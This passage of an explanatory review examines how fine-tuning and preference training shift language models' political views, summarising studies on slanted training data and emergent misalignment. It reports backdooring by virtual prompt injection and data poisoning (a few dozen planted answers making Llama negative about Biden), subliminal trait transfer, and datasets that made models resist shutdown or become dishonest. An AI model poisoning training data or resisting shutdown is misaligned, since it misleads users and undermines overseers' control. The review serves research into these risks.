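A simplified model shows how much this matters. Suppose an assistant gives a conservative answer to a certain kind of question with probability p, and training adjusts a single number, the log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)). If the learning rate is η, each conservative example raises z by η(1 − p) and each progressive example lowers it by ηp. With a conservative and b progressive examples, the pushes cancel when p = a/(a + b), the same proportion that minimises the loss in pretraining. With only conservative examples, nothing cancels and p keeps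 rising towards 1. The number of examples N needed to move from z₀ to z₁ is then approximately

$$N \approx \frac{(z_1 + e^{z_1}) - (z_0 + e^{z_0})}{\eta}$$

At an illustrative learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 31 examples to raise p from 10% to 50%, and another 102 to raise it from 50% to 90%. The early examples have the most effect because the model assigns them the lowest probability. A real model adjusts billions of numbers, so these counts are not predictions.

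The format of the examples also matters. Unlike an article, a fine-tuning example pairs a user's question with the assistant's answer, and researchers later test the model in the same format. Fine-tuning is the last training stage in these experiments, so no later training overwrites its effect.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tracked how quickly such a shift happens. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, always rewarding the same side of a cultural divide, such as individualism against collectivism. They then asked new questions without answer options, and another model rated the replies on a scale where 4 was balanced and 7 was fully on the trained side. The average score across both training directions rose from 4.0 to 5.5 after 48 examples, each seen once, but reached only 6.1 after 1,314 training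 steps, or about three passes through the data. The first 48 examples therefore produced almost three quarters of the shift.

The training also made the model worse at arguing the other side on request. When told to take the opposing view, the fully trained model still chose the side it was trained on in almost every multiple-choice question. Its open-ended answers leaned towards the requested side, but less than before the training.

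### What a count of examples leaves out

Two models fine-tuned on the same number of examples can receive different amounts of training. The number of parameter updates is roughly the number of examples times the number of passes, divided by the batch size, and the size of each update depends on the learning rate.

In one of the experiments below, training on 1,000 examples in three passes, with 16 examples per batch, adjusted the model about 190 times. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) used only 33 examples to make a small model more conservative, but ran 20 passes with 10 examples per batch, which adjusted the model 80 times. That is more than 40% as many adjustments with about a thirtieth as many examples.

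Each extra pass over the training data usually adds less than the one before, and too many passes or too high a learning rate can damage a model. Three of the twelve versions of Llama that Dierking and colleagues trained gave almost no probability to either permitted answer by the end of training.

Learning rates in these studies ranged from 0.000007 to 0.0002. The highest was for LoRA, which usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so the rates are not directly comparable. For GPT-3.5, Wachter and colleagues could choose only the number of passes over the training data, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service controlled the other settings.

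### A thousand answers on one topic

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed test of how slant spreads, though it used models that are now old. The researchers started with survey questions from the Pew Research Center and used GPT-4 to expand them into about 6,000 questions on six topics. GPT-4 then wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question without naming a political side.

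The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for three passes and GPT-3.5 for two passes on about 1,000 answers from one topic and one side. They removed training questions that touched on any of the other five topics. GPT-4 then labelled the models' new answers as left, neutral or right, and human annotators mostly agreed with its labels. The bias score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right).

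The table shows Llama 2's scores before and after training on answers about gender and sexuality.

| Topic of the test questions | Before | After left-leaning answers | After right-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sexuality (trained) | −0.78 | −0.96 | +0.34 |
| Economy and inequality | −0.66 | −0.94 | +0.59 |
| Race | −0.83 | −0.95 | +0.33 |
| Crime and guns | −0.06 | −0.68 | +0.18 |
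| Immigration | −0.02 | −0.82 | +0.22 |
| Science | 0.00 | −0.53 | +0.09 |

Training on right-leaning answers about gender moved the model further on economic questions than on gender, possibly because the gender answers were mild. GPT-4 labelled only 43% of its own right-leaning answers about gender as right-leaning and 49% as neutral, which gives the training set a score of +0.35. After training, Llama 2 scored +0.34 on gender, and it came similarly close to the training set's score on each of the other topics when it was trained on them. The researchers seem to have tested the trained topic with the same questions they used in training, so these matches may partly reflect memorised answers. This problem doesn't affect the scores on the five topics left out of each training run.

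GPT-3.5 moved further. The same kind of training on gender moved its score from −0.11 to +0.82 on crime and guns, and from −0.29 to +0.80 on immigration. However, the slant did not always spread to other topics. Training Llama 2 on right-leaning answers about immigration moved its score on crime and guns to the left, from −0.06 to −0.25.

Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of data, training Llama 2 on 100, 500 or 1,000 answers about gender. A hundred left-leaning answers moved its score on immigration from near zero to about −0.7. A hundred right-leaning answers moved it well to the right on economics and race but hardly at all on immigration, where it shifted gradually as the researchers added more answers. Beyond 100 examples, adding more generally had less effect, as the simplified model predicts.

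They then mixed the 1,000 political answers with 10,000 or 52,000 examples from Alpaca, a general-purpose fine-tuning set. Even in the larger mix, where only about one example in 50 was political, the model shifted substantially. Examples about recipes or grammar dilute the political ones but don't contradict them.

These scores probably overstate how slanted the models would be in ordinary use. When generating answers, the researchers asked for "a distinct political ideology", which may have led a model that would normally give both sides to pick one. The result also depends on the questions. When the researchers switched to the Political Compass Test, with Claude 3 Sonnet judging the answers, right-leaning training on gender moved Llama 2 by only 0.15, compared with an average of 0.60 on the five untrained topics in the main test. GPT-3.5 still moved by 0.82.

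Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to shift, but the evidence is mixed. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 often shifted less than the 7-billion-parameter version, and GPT-3.5 differed from both in other ways besides size.

### A few slanted answers in a general training set

A developer is more likely to overlook a handful of slanted answers than a whole partisan dataset. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) tested the first case in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, fine-tuning the original 7-billion-parameter Llama for three passes over Alpaca's roughly 52,000 examples.

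The researchers wrote questions about Joe Biden and had an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, answer them with an instruction to be subtly negative where appropriate. They deleted the instruction, replaced a small part of the Alpaca training data with the questions and answers, and tested the trained model on 200 new questions about Biden. The model behaved as if every question about Biden came with the deleted instruction, so the researchers call the method virtual prompt injection.

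| Slanted answers | Share of the training set | Negative answers about Biden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 26 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 52 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 520 | 1% | 44.5% |

Doubling the number again, to 1,040, had no further effect. Training used each of the 26 answers three times, so 78 exposures were enough to make a quarter of the model's answers negative. The slanted answers' share of the whole training set is a misleading measure, because Alpaca's questions cover every kind of task and the slanted answers were probably a large part of what the set contained about Biden.

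The effect levelled off at about the slant of the training answers. Given the negative instruction, text-davinci-003 answered 44% of the test questions about Biden negatively. Many of the questions, such as a request to list Biden's achievements, leave little room for criticism.

This limit may also explain the differences between topics. With 520 slanted answers, negative responses rose from 6% to 72% when the topic was OpenAI, but only from 10% to 32% when it was abortion. Text-davinci-003 itself, with the instruction, was negative in 76.5% of its answers about OpenAI and 34% of those about abortion, so the trained model had almost reached the limit on both topics. With training toward positive answers, positive responses about abortion rose from 35.5% to 73%. Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion is harder to shift because the pretraining data contains much more about it. Comparing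 smaller numbers of examples, before the effect levels off, would test this explanation better.

The slant barely changed answers on comparable topics. Chen and colleagues found that slant spread to other topics even when they mixed in Alpaca data, so ordinary examples alone can't explain the difference. The content may explain it, since answers about gender express a general outlook that also applies to taxes or guns, while criticism of Biden can be just a view of one person.

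ChatGPT rated the quality of each example, and filtering by those ratings removed most of the slanted answers. This brought negative answers about Biden down to roughly the clean model's level, but it worked less well for abortion.

### Dozens of examples and finer positions

Wachter and colleagues used the smallest sets, and report shifts from "two to three dozen instruction pairs". Their examples were questions based on the 12 items of a psychological scale of American conservatism, each with an answer of one or two sentences. They trained GPT-3.5 for 10 passes over its set to make it left-leaning and 5 to make it right-leaning. They trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for 20 passes on 16 left-leaning or 33 right-leaning pairs.

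The largest measured change was in how often the models took a position. The researchers asked the models whether they agreed or disagreed with 105 political statements. Unmodified GPT-3.5 avoided a clear answer 92.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the left-leaning version and 1.7% for the right-leaning version. For Llama, avoidance fell from 55% to 3.5% in the left-leaning version and 12.6% in the right-leaning version. When the trained versions took a position, their answers leaned in the intended directions. The statements covered much the same issues as the training scale, so the results provide little evidence about whether the slant spreads to other subjects.

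A few dozen examples can therefore make a cautious model partisan, but a precise position is harder to teach. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to train five versions of a model, from progressive left to conservative right. They grouped 447 American politicians by the bills they had co-sponsored and turned the politicians' public statements into questions and answers. Each position had between 2,093 and 6,843 question-and-answer pairs, plus other tasks such as ranking political statements. They trained Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two stages, with two passes over the data in each.

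On the 20-point economic axis of the Political Compass, the progressive-left and centrist versions ended 7.4 points apart on average, compared with 2.4 when the researchers only instructed models that had not been fine-tuned to adopt those positions. But the progressive-left and ordinary left-wing versions were only 1.0 point apart and the two right-wing versions 1.9 points apart, and neither difference was statistically significant. The test used only three base models, so it could have missed a real difference. However, politicians in neighbouring groups also agree on most issues, so much of the training data for those versions favoured the same positions.

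Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, used far more text. He fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for two passes on 34,434 left-leaning snippets (7.6 million tokens) to make LeftWingGPT, and on 31,848 right-leaning ones (6.8 million tokens) to make RightWingGPT. The snippets came from magazines, books and generated answers. Both models moved in the intended direction on 11 political questionnaires. A third model, trained on 14,293 longer texts meant to reconcile the two sides, ended closer to the centre. Rozado did not try smaller sets, so the study does not show whether less text would have been enough.

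The change also appeared outside questionnaires. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), left- and right-wing versions of GPT mostly wrote policy recommendations that matched their training.

### Which results can be compared

The 2023 and 2024 results in this table are out of date because developers have since replaced the models involved. Wachter and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in 2025, when it was already old.

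| Study | Model | Slanted examples | Passes | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 7B | 26 among 52,000 | 3 | Negative answers about Biden | 0% to 26% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2 7B | 1,000, right-leaning, on gender | 3 | Bias score on economic questions | −0.66 to +0.59 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 1,000, right-leaning, on gender | 2 | Bias score on economic questions | −0.78 to +0.75 |
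| Rozado, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 31,848, right-leaning | 2 | 11 questionnaires | Moved right |
| Wachter and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.2 1B | 33, right-leaning | 20 | Statements without a clear answer | 55% to 12.6% |
| Paschalides and colleagues, 2025 | Three models, 2.7B to 8B | 2,093 to 6,843 answers per position, plus other tasks | 2 per stage | Economic gap between progressive-left and centrist versions | 7.4 points |
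| Dierking and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.1 | 48, on cultural values | Less than 1 | Seven-point scale | 4.0 to 5.5 |

Comparisons within a study, such as Yan and colleagues' results for 26 and 52 slanted answers, are the most reliable. Ranking the studies by number of examples would be a mistake, because a model that stops avoiding questions has changed in a different way from one that switches sides, and training on 33 examples alone is not equivalent to training on 33 among 52,000. The results for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also don't show which is easier to shift, because the training settings differed.

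Leftward and rightward shifts are also hard to compare. Llama 2 started at −0.83 on race, so it could move only 0.17 further left but 1.83 to the right. A larger rightward shift there doesn't mean conservative examples are more powerful.

A shift after fine-tuning may not come from the political content of the data. Chen and colleagues' model moved to the left after training on Alpaca alone. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary tasks such as summarising also changed models' scores, by amounts that depended on the prompt. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes ideological shifts from fine-tuning data that was not openly political. A sound experiment therefore needs a control model trained on neutral examples. Yan and colleagues trained one by adding ordinary answers about Biden instead of slanted ones, and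 only 0.5% of its answers were negative.

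## Slant from data that is not openly political

Companies that fine-tune a model for their own use rarely train it on partisan answers. They are more likely to use business advice, staff policies or product descriptions, but this kind of text can also shift a model's politics. In the main study of this effect, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* by Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, training on a few dozen answers about office policy moved a model to the left on subjects such as criminal justice and health.

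### Answers about economics, offices and music

The researchers started with 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base for raising revenue. Claude Opus 4 answered each question from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The researchers instructed it to write dry academic prose and not to mention political parties or politicians or use partisan vocabulary. The right-leaning answer about the tax base focuses on how taxing capital distorts investment, and the left-leaning one focuses on how the rich receive most capital income. Every set of answers passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

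The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on each set for four passes. They then asked open-ended questions on subjects the training data did not cover, and the original GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). Before fine-tuning, the model scored about 0.58. The researchers also tested smaller sets like those a business might use. The table gives the average token count for one pass over each kind of set.

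| Training answers | Examples | Tokens (approx.) | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | 46,000 | −0.186 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | 46,000 | +0.168 |
| Business and finance, right-leaning | 62 | 9,700 | −0.135 |
| Business and finance, left-leaning | 62 | 9,700 | +0.131 |
| Workplace policy, progressive | 50 | 7,000 | +0.152 |

The 62 business answers therefore produced about three quarters of the shift from the economics answers, and the 50 workplace answers produced about 90% of the left-leaning shift. Most of the slant carried over to other subjects, since the shift on new economics questions was only slightly larger, at about 0.25 in each direction. Answers to control questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, moved by no more than 0.05.

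The shortest dataset had 100 short answers about musical taste, or about 5,000 tokens. The answers favored country music in the right-leaning version and pop, indie and hip-hop in the left-leaning version. Across ten political subjects, training GPT-4.1 on the right-leaning version shifted it by 0.22, slightly more than the 0.20 shift from right-leaning economics answers.

The data avoids party politics, but some of it contains value judgements and is less innocuous than the paper's title suggests. The workplace answers recommend pay equity audits and warn that office attendance rules burden under-represented groups, which many readers would recognise as progressive positions. One of the country-music answers praises songs with "lyrics that aren't filthy".

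### How well the result holds up

One weakness is that GPT-4.1 rated the answers of its own fine-tuned copies. When three other models rated the same answers, their scores for each subject had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the original scores. The estimated size of the shifts varied more. For example, the shifts were −0.14 and +0.24 when rated by GPT-4o, compared with 0.20 in both directions when rated by GPT-4.1.

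The researchers also ran tests that needed no judge. In one, the model chose between a left-wing and a right-wing answer to each of 159 questions. The original model chose the left-wing answer 70% of the time, the right-leaning economics version 42% and the left-leaning version 86%. These figures are averages over both answer orders, because the order had a large effect. The right-leaning version chose the left-wing answer 23% of the time when it came second and 62% when it came first.

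On OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 questions from Pew surveys, the researchers measured how much closer the model's answers were to Democrats' than to Republicans'. The score was +0.05 for the original model, +0.01 after right-leaning economics training and +0.07 after left-leaning training. These changes are much smaller than the main result, but they are also on a narrower scale. The score can't exceed the average distance between the two parties' own answers, and Democrats and Republicans answer many survey questions similarly.

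The result was weaker on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. Training on right-leaning economics answers moved it by only −0.04, and training on left-leaning ones moved it by +0.09. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training. On the economics data, GPT-4.1 updated its parameters 800 times, with one example per batch, while Gemma updated its parameters about 100 times because its batches were larger.

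The balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right by about 0.05. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, they moved it from −8.4 to −3.5, slightly further than the right-leaning answers did (to −4.0). They moved Gemma's open-ended answers by −0.06, again further than the right-leaning set did. This is probably because both models start left of centre, so answers that treat both sides equally move them towards the middle.

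This makes the balanced version a better baseline than the original model. Compared with that baseline, training on the right-leaning economics answers moved GPT-4.1 by about 0.15, and training on the left-leaning ones moved it by about 0.25. Gemma's open-ended answers no longer show a rightward effect, but its forced choices do. Gemma picked the left-wing answer 39% of the time before training, 32% after balanced training and 21% after right-leaning training.

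The study's most alarming finding is that the fine-tuned models sometimes endorsed extreme views, including claims about race and intelligence. On 85 prompts designed to draw out far-right content, the average extremity score rose from 0.14 to 0.40 after right-leaning economics training, and to 0.29 after the balanced training used as a baseline. More than half of the increase therefore occurred without any right-leaning answers. The right-leaning version also gave more extreme answers to far-left prompts, so some of the change looks like a general loss of caution.

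The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions and answers from think tanks' websites to check that the effect did not depend on text written by a model. Training on 147 examples from conservative and free-market organisations moved the model by −0.07, and training on 92 from progressive ones moved it by +0.11. These examples were openly political, so they are weaker evidence that slant spreads from innocuous data.

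The margins of error, which reflect variation between test questions, also leave out how much the result would change by chance if the researchers repeated the training. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that some datasets with an unexpected effect on a model do not produce it again when the training is repeated.

### The same examples in a prompt

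To find out how much of the shift required training, Graham and colleagues put five of the economics answers into the original model's instructions and told it to keep the same perspective on every topic. On economics questions, this produced most of the shift that fine-tuning had, in both directions. On other subjects, the left-leaning examples moved the model by about 0.15, compared with 0.20 from fine-tuning, and the right-leaning examples moved it by 0.01.

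The researchers suggest that developers could use such a prompt to preview the effects of fine-tuning with little compute. That would have worked for the left-leaning data, but it would have missed nearly all of the rightward shift. On criminal justice, the prompt with right-leaning examples moved the model slightly to the left, while fine-tuning moved it about 0.3 to the right. The comparison also favors fine-tuning, which used 200 examples while the prompt used five.

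### The kind of person who would write the answers

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model answer like the kind of person who would have written the training data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by many kinds of author, and an author's opinions on different issues tend to be correlated. Someone who argues against taxes on capital, for instance, is more likely than average to oppose environmental regulation. Writing like a free-market economist makes all 200 right-leaning answers more probable, so training strengthens that consistent character, which researchers call a persona, and makes the model more likely to express the character's other opinions too.

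This idea developed from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes their most informative control, in which they presented the same code as material for a security course, where there is a good reason to write it. The effect largely disappeared.

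Betley and colleagues later found that harmless data can have similar effects, which they called weird generalization. A model trained on outdated bird names answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Ye and colleagues list a pro-Israel slant among that work's other side effects.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad advice, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many separate features. Of 2.1 million features, ten were identified as most strongly controlling the misaligned behaviour. The strongest usually responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed such answers.

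*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) linked similar features in four open models to web texts about villains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a group of persona-related directions in a model before any fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

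Graham and colleagues' tests on food safety provide some support for the persona account, though they did not look for such features. They trained GPT-4.1 on 100 factually accurate answers written in the voice of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. The model became less willing to challenge people who described dangerous delusions, such as a plan to stop taking insulin. Its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58 on a scale of 0 to 1. The training data changed the model's factual slant without containing false claims, and the voice of the answers is the most likely cause.

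### Political neurons

The closest political counterpart to the work on persona features uses openly political data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. They used the six-topic dataset of Chen and colleagues and made a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each model for every topic. They then compared the activity of individual neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers, as each pair processed the same text. Each neuron's score was the typical size of the difference:

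$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\left(a_j^{\text{right}} - a_j^{\text{left}}\right)^2}$$

Here a is the neuron's activity at token j, and T is the number of tokens in the answers. About 4.35% of neurons had high scores on all six topics, and the researchers called these general political neurons. Another 0.65% or so were specific to a topic.

The researchers tested whether these neurons affect answers by copying their activity from a right-leaning model into the original model as it wrote. Copying activity from the general neurons moved answers to the right on every topic, while copying it from the topic-specific ones mainly affected their own topic. The models therefore seem to represent political leaning partly as a single quantity that applies to many issues, which would allow training on one issue to affect answers on the others.

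However, freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other topics by only about 20%, so most of the spread must have come through other parts of the model. The experiment also does not show whether training on answers about music or office policy affects the same neurons.

### Where the persona account falls short

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to questions that were further from the training data. They tested models with 14 billion to 32 billion parameters and measured distance using the original model's internal activity. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. When they only told a model to act evil, they found no consistent relationship of this kind. The effect of training was therefore more limited than a new character,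 which should appear in answers to every kind of question.

The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises and insecure code as ordinary advice, keeping the content the same. This reduced misaligned answers by about half on average. If those answers came from a persona inferred from the content alone, changing the format should not have reduced them.

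Another difficulty is that a character can have mixed politics. Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on the opinions of a snobbish professor of classical music. The model moved right on personal relationships and left on the environment, with almost no overall shift. Models trained on right-leaning economics answers even chose "right" over "left" and "clockwise" over "anticlockwise" slightly more often when asked about physical directions, which word association explains better than any character does.

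The clearest negative result for political slant comes from *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026), which fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5 32B on answers to a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy was trained on 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and the other on 98 naming teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

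Both models' political answers changed considerably, but in much the same way. They expressed more support than the original model for both gun rights and abortion. When asked to explain unusual answers, they often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. The two training sets shared a format and differed only in the teams, so the format probably caused most of the change. Training on blunt one-line preferences may have taught the models to state opinions, or damaged their ability to answer consistently.

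The musical answers shifted GPT-4.1 in clear partisan directions with about the same number of examples. They included reasons and values, while a list of team names reveals little about a person beyond where they might live. The models and training settings also differed, so content may not fully explain the difference in results.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the persona account over the simplest one. In the weaker version, training strengthens a group of associated traits, which appear most strongly in situations that resemble the training data. The evidence rules out the simplest version, in which the model replaces one complete character with another. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the possibility that harmful training also makes a model worse at telling personas apart.

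### Limiting the spread

A developer might hope to keep a trained behaviour within its subject by training more gently. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested this with unsafe advice and flattery, using five models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. They compared the rate of the behaviour on the training subject, p_in, with its rate on another subject, p_out, and found a relationship that was roughly the same for all five models:

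$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal distribution, and α and β depend on the pair of subjects. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along this line but barely changed the line. Gentler training reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the intended behaviour.

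Training only the last three layers of the network reduced the spread of unsafe advice but not of flattery, which spread almost completely to other subjects whichever layers the researchers trained. They did not test political slant, so it is unclear which pattern it would follow.

The context of training also affects how far a behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained models under special instructions, such as to act as a playful mentor. The trained behaviour spread more widely if they had first taught the model to respond under those instructions much as it normally would. This suggests that slanted answers in an assistant's usual voice should spread furthest. The evidence from GPT-4.1 is mixed. Training on right-leaning economics answers in a conversational style shifted its open-ended answers less than training on the academic versions did (0.13 against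 0.20), but shifted its forced choices more.

### Mixing in general data

Adding ordinary examples can also limit the spread. Graham and colleagues mixed their 200 economics answers with 200 general ones, mostly about programming and everyday tasks. The left-leaning shift fell by about half, from 0.20 to 0.10, but was still statistically significant on all ten political subjects. The right-leaning shift fell from 0.20 to 0.02 and was significant on only two.

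The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing left lean, which works against one shift and with the other. It may also have mattered that the original GPT-4.1 wrote the general answers, since training on them probably pulled the model back towards its usual way of answering.

Openly political answers may keep their effect under more dilution. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Llama 2 still shifted substantially when only about one example in 50 was political. If a model has to infer a persona from indirect signs, ordinary answers may weaken that inference, whereas an explicit opinion about immigration requires none. The two studies used different models and training settings, so the comparison is only suggestive. A one-to-one mix is also much less diluted than a developer's full fine-tuning set, which might contain 50 workplace answers among two million others.

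Experiments on emergent misalignment mixed bad answers with data that directly opposed them. Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied how many were wrong. Misaligned behaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% was insecure. Activity in the model's internal "toxic persona" feature rose when just 5% of the data was wrong, a level at which tests of the model's answers detected no problem. A similar internal measurement might also detect a political shift too small to show up in a questionnaire.

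The variety of slanted data matters as well as its share. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. This fits the persona account, since bad answers on several subjects are stronger evidence of a bad author than bad answers on one.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

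In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training text that contains no visible trace of it, whereas a careful reader could find a viewpoint in the text used in the economics and music experiments. Cloud and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, instructed one model, the teacher, to have a trait such as an obsession with cats, and then had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. When they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone, it sometimes developed the same preference for cats.

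The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model, probably because the instruction slightly changes the probabilities of all the teacher's outputs, including numbers, in a way particular to that model. A student with the same parameters can reproduce those changes only by moving towards the teacher's whole state, which includes the preference for cats. In a different model, the same numbers have no such connection with cats.

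For this reason, Graham and colleagues used Claude to write the data for GPT-4.1, so subliminal learning is unlikely to explain their results. The risk is also limited when developers train on answers from another company's model. It is greater when they use one of their own models to write training data for its successor, because filtering out political text would not remove the signal.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and that researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, training all of a model's parameters instead may carry less risk.

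A related method requires no new text at all. Ye and colleagues describe logit-linear selection, which picks examples from an existing dataset. For each question x and answer y, it measures how much an instruction s to hold some trait would raise the answer's probability:

$$\text{score} = \log p(y \mid s, x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

Training a model on only the highest-scoring examples can pass on the trait, even though each example is an ordinary answer from the existing dataset. The method was designed for preference data and worked less well in supervised fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues used it to make one dataset for each of eight behaviours, and only four of these datasets had a clear effect.

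Other kinds of innocuous data also have similar effects on different models. Ye and colleagues built an automated search for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. The search found 6,575 sets that affected Qwen3 1.7B, for instance by making it encourage drunk driving or answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. About 72% of these sets had the same effect on all five other Llama and Qwen models tested, though the effects were often modest.

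Reading the data helped little in predicting its effects. When 21 machine-learning researchers were asked to name a behaviour that the data caused, in a test with 64 of the sets, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, partly because it often answered that the model would resist being shut down, which was an effect of two thirds of the sets. Ye and colleagues also cite a dataset that was meant to teach business skills but made Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, more dishonest, a problem that was discovered only after release.

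## Preference training and reinforcement learning

A model can also acquire a slant from judgements of its answers, even without slanted text to imitate. In preference training and reinforcement learning, a person or a program judges which answers are better, and training makes answers like those more likely. If the judgements slightly favour one side of a political question, the trained model can favour that side much more strongly.

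### From comparisons to updates

A reward model, trained on comparisons between pairs of answers, gives each answer a score r. The difference between two scores predicts which answer the judges would choose:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer marked as better and y_l is the other. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that judges would choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time.

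In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward model scores the assistant's own answers. Developers also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because otherwise the assistant could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give a formula for the model that this process approaches. With β as the strength of the penalty, it is

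$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the probability that the starting model gave the answer, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and updates the assistant on the pairs themselves. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give its loss, which for one pair is

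$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where π_θ is the model in training. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. What the two answers have in common largely cancels out, so each update acts mainly on how they differ. With β at 0.1, a typical setting, doubling the probability of the better answer and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.63. The same pair can therefore keep pushing the model in the same direction for many passes.

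### How a small preference grows

Suppose an assistant answers questions about rent control in two ways, equally well and equally often. One answer stresses tenants' security, and the other stresses housing supply. Raters choose the first 52.5% of the time, so the reward model learns to score it 0.1 higher. By the formula above, training then multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.1/β). The table gives the result for this gap and two others.

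| Comparisons won by the tenants' version | Score gap | Share of answers after training, β = 0.1 | Share of answers after training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.2% | 0.05 | 62% | 73% |
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 73% | 88% |
| 55.0% | 0.2 | 88% | 98% |

A 2.5-point lean among the raters becomes a 23-point lean in the assistant, or 38 points if the penalty is half as strong. These figures assume that training reaches the optimum. Real training usually stops earlier, so the shift would normally be smaller.

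The number of comparisons does not appear in the calculation. Once the reward model has been trained on enough of them to learn the gap, doubling their number would not change the result. If the reward model has learned to reward something broader, such as a concern for tenants and workers, the gap also applies to every answer it scores, including those on subjects that no rater judged.

An auditor would need about 1,600 comparisons on the subject to clearly distinguish a 52.5% split from an even one. If every comparison instead favours the same side, the score gap that best fits the data has no upper limit, and the size of the shift depends on how long the developer trains.

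### Early evidence of a leftward shift

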